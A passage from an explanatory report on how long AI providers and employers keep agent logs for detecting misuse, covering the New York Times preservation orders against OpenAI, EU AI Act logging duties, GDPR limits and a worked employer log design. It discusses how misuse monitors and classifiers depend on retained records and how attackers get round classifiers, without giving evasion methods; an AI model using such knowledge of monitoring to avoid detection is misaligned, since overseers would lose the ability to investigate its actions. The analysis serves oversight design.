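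Updates illustrate the difficulty. A customer can check that the protected area runs exactly the software it approved. But OpenAI needs to change its classifiers whenever attackers find a way around them, and each change produces software the customer has not approved. If the customer insists on reviewing every update, attackers may have weeks to use the old weakness, but if it accepts updates automatically, it is trusting OpenAI again.

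### How much retention improves detection

Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor OpenAI's preview of PSP includes a catch rate, with or without stored text. The closest independent evidence comes from the experiments on judging a series of requests, in which memory helped detectors catch more attacks. But the memory in those experiments covered a set of test conversations, so the results don't show how much safety a hospital gains by keeping its prompts for 30 days instead of seven.

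Anthropic could measure this by rerunning its detectors on the stored records of confirmed cases as if it had kept only one day of text, then seven, 30 and so on. It could then count how many attacks it would still have found and how many legitimate customers it would have flagged. The result would be biased towards attacks that 30 days of records are enough to reveal, because the company would not know about the others. But it would still show whether the last three weeks of the window improve detection much.

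Determining whether the June rule's benefits outweighed its drawbacks would require the records of ZDR customers, and Anthropic had been keeping those records for less than three months when it began restoring ZDR. With EFS, the relevant records are in the customers' own accounts, so an outside researcher who wanted to repeat the measurement would need each customer's permission.

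## Court orders and European law on keeping logs

A court can override a provider's choice of how long to keep its customers' text. This happened to OpenAI in 2025, in a copyright case unrelated to misuse detection. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on millions of its articles, and other news organisations joined in. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their work.

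### The order to stop deleting

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). In January, she had refused a similar request and asked OpenAI whether it could set the deleted chats aside or anonymise them. By May, OpenAI still had not said it would do so without an order, and the news organisations suing it had argued that users were deleting a significant number of conversations.

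The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most API customers. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions as ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI never stored the ZDR customers' text, so it had none to preserve. It would normally have deleted the other API customers' text after 30 days.

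OpenAI appealed and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. An investigator looking for hackers could make the same argument, since people who misuse an agent have more reason than most to delete their records.

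The duty ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving the outputs of accounts linked to almost 90 web domains named by the news organisations, wherever the users were. Preserving only those accounts' new outputs is much closer to a misuse investigation, in which the provider keeps records of a few suspicious accounts for longer and deletes the rest on schedule.

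### The demand for 20 million conversations

The news organisations also asked to read chats, first 1.4 billion of them and later a sample of 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the sample was a random selection of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. These chats therefore predate the ones that OpenAI had to preserve under the May order.

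OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that at most 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations might support the claim that ChatGPT recited articles word for word. That is 200 to 1,200 chats, which makes them about as rare as misuse in the earlier examples. But a search would have left out the harmless conversations, which anyone estimating how often copying happens also needs.

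Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he called her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), a law firm's note, adds that he said the chats differed from wiretapped phone calls because users had given them to OpenAI voluntarily.

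OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* states that the company complied, after removing or masking personal details and restricting how the plaintiffs could copy the chats. The Times had said that no user's privacy was at risk. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* expresses doubt that anonymisation can protect users. This is reasonable because software can delete a name and a phone number but may leave a description of someone's job, illness and home town that identifies them just as well.

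In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions. They alleged that OpenAI had concealed two samples, of about 10 million and 78 million chats, which it had already searched for its own purposes, according to a report that month on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI denied concealing them, and in August it also denied breaking the preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The copyright question was still open on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

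### Records kept for one purpose and demanded for another

The court could reach ChatGPT users' messages in a copyright dispute because the messages existed, even though neither the users nor OpenAI had intended them for that purpose. A court could also reach logs that a provider keeps to catch hackers. A customer's competitor might want them in a patent case, or a former employee in a claim for unfair dismissal.

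A provider that keeps more text therefore takes on a risk it cannot measure in advance. Under Anthropic's rule of keeping prompts for at least 30 days, for example, the company held a month of text from banks and law firms that a US court could order it to preserve or produce. If the customer stores the text, a plaintiff may demand it from the customer instead. A log of times, tool names and hashes would be subject to the same demands but would reveal much less.

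Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. But deleting data is also legally risky. A lawyer for the Daily News accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Once a company expects a lawsuit, US law generally requires it to keep relevant records, so a short retention window protects the company only if the window was already its normal practice.

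### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

European law can require a company to keep logs before any dispute arises. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does so for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery or medical devices, and AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing.

Suppose the retail chain in the opening example rents an agent that ranks job applicants. Three articles of the Act divide the logging duties between the software firm that supplies the agent (the Act's "provider") and the chain that uses it (the "deployer").

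| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Software firm | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Software firm | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Retail chain | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Both companies must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Authorities can also ask the software firm for its logs.

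The Act is vague about what the logs must contain. They must help identify risks and significant changes to the system, and let the software firm and the chain monitor how it works. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It does not specify whether the hiring agent's log must include prompts or record who approved each tool call.

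These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses and in August 2027 for products. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Even then, the duties would not cover most of the agents in the cases described earlier. A coding agent, an IT-support agent or an agent that reads supplier payments does not normally count as high-risk, although the harm from misusing one can be severe. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The company that supplies the underlying model has separate duties, but Articles 19 and 26 don't require it to keep six months of API logs. GTG-1002 used a general coding tool, so Anthropic would not have had any more records of the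 attacks under these articles.

### Limits under European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the logging of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Four of its requirements matter most here.

A company first needs a lawful basis. If the AI Act requires a log, the company can rely on that legal obligation. Otherwise it will usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires that the interest is genuine, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the person's rights do not outweigh it. Under the GDPR's preamble, network security counts as such an interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Employees' consent is rarely a good basis, because they may not feel free to refuse their employer.

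Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for a stated purpose and not reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires, and storage limitation limits how long the company may keep it in a form that identifies people.

The EU's Court of Justice applied two of these principles in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi copied data on about a third of its private customers into a test database and then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got access to data on about 322,000 people. The Court ruled that Digi could in principle copy the data for testing, because that might be compatible with the original purpose, but could not keep the copy after the tests ended. A company that copies prompts to tune a misuse detector would face the same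 issue.

A log can still fall under the GDPR after names are replaced with codes. In September 2025 the Court ruled in a case involving the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. The board had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors, replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such data can be personal for one organisation but not for another, depending on whether each has reasonable means to identify the people. The board had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the board could identify who had written them. The case arose under the separate rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

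The end-user identifiers that developers send to OpenAI are therefore personal data for a developer who holds the matching email addresses. Whether they are also personal data for OpenAI depends on how easily it could trace an identifier to a person. This would be much harder with a keyed hash attached only to times and token counts than with a plain hash and full prompts. The judgment does not specify how hard tracing must be for an identifier not to count as personal data, so a cautious provider would treat the identifiers as personal data.

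Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is also enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, though a company may have another lawful ground for the transfer. The agreement that ended OpenAI's preservation duty gives no reason for excluding European data, but this conflict of laws is a plausible explanation.

### One employer's log

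Suppose the accounts employee works for a French company where 400 people each give an agent about 15 tasks a working day. Over six months with 125 working days, the log will record about 750,000 tasks. If one employee is committing fraud, fewer than 2,000 of those tasks will be hers, and about 748,000 will be her colleagues'.

The payment agent is not high-risk, so the company cannot use the AI Act's six-month minimum to justify its log. It has to write down its purpose, which is to detect and investigate misuse of agents, and show that each field is necessary. It should probably also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks, because the log systematically monitors employees. It might then choose these rules:

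| Record | Kept for | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, staff code, agent, parent record, permitted scope, tool and number of payments read | Six months | Security team |
| List that links staff codes to names | Six months after the code's last use | One manager outside the security team, on a written request |
| Prompts, outputs and tool arguments | Seven days | Two investigators, only after an alert |
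| File on a suspected case | Until the inquiry and any legal dispute end | Investigators and lawyers |

The company keeps the text for the shortest time because it is the most sensitive. An employee might ask the agent to draft a message about her illness or a dispute with her boss. Seven days is long enough even if a monitor takes a day to raise an alert and a long weekend follows. If someone spread a fraud over 40 days, the company would lose the text of the early steps but could still see which payments the agent had read and under whose permission.

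The company has to tell staff about the log before logging starts. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's chat messages, including some to his brother and fiancée. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had told him in advance how far its monitoring would go. In Germany, a works council would usually have to agree to the log as well.

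People can also ask to see records about themselves. A self-employed supplier might want to know when and why the agent read his payments. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the Court of Justice held that a customer could obtain the dates and purposes of searches of his data. He could learn which employees had made the searches only if he needed their names to exercise his rights. The French company therefore has to log a purpose for each task and be able to give the supplier his entries without identifying the employee.

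Deletion of logs should be automatic and include backups. If a lawsuit begins, the company can suspend deletion for the people and dates in dispute and let the other logs expire.

The purpose of a log also limits how it can be used later. If a manager wants to rank staff by how many tasks their agents complete, the company can't simply reuse the security log. The AI Act classes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, which would probably include an AI system that did the ranking. A misuse monitor that scores each employee's sessions might also be high-risk, and the company would then have to keep the monitor's own logs for at least six months. It is debatable whether the category covers monitors intended only for security.

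### Whether it is proportionate to log everyone

European regulators have accepted that security can justify keeping logs for months. In 2021 the French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended keeping records of who accessed a system for six months to a year, and longer if a company could show a particular need. EU cybersecurity rules from 2024 require cloud companies, among others, to keep security logs for a period the companies set in advance. The practical argument for keeping logs this long is that nobody knows at the start which account will matter. The key theft at METR went unnoticed for three weeks, and an investigator with only the previous day's records could not have worked out when it began.

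Italy's authority has been much stricter about data on employees. Its 2024 guidance allows employers to keep the metadata of staff emails for generally no more than 21 days, unless they can justify more and follow an additional labour-law procedure. The two authorities were considering different records, so they don't directly contradict each other. But an agent's log resembles both kinds, since it shows who accessed which data and what an employee did during the day. A company with offices in Lyon and Milan might need to keep the same agent's logs for a different period in each.

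Civil-liberties groups object on principle to recording everyone to find a few wrongdoers. Digital Rights Ireland persuaded the Court of Justice in 2014 to strike down an EU law that made telecom companies keep data on everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The Court criticised the law for covering people without even an indirect link to serious crime. In a 2020 case brought partly by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the Court again rejected general retention for fighting crime, but allowed it for a limited time against a serious threat to national security.

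Those judgments concern laws that force telecom companies to store data for the state, so they do not decide what an employer or an AI provider may keep for its own security. A later case, which La Quadrature du Net lost in 2024, may be a better guide. The Court allowed France to require internet providers to keep everyone's IP addresses, even to pursue ordinary copyright infringement, if the addresses were stored strictly apart from other data so that nobody could draw detailed conclusions about a person's life. The French company's separate list of names is a similar safeguard.

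The objection to blanket logging is therefore much stronger against full text than against sparse records kept under codes. A company would struggle to show a regulator that it needs to keep text for another month without figures on how many more attacks this would reveal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such figures.

Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act leaves some doubt about how long logs must be kept, because its six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. A privacy regulator could argue that the GDPR's general principle of storage limitation is enough to require earlier deletion. A company could reply that only a law with a specific shorter period overrides the minimum, since otherwise the minimum would have very little effect.
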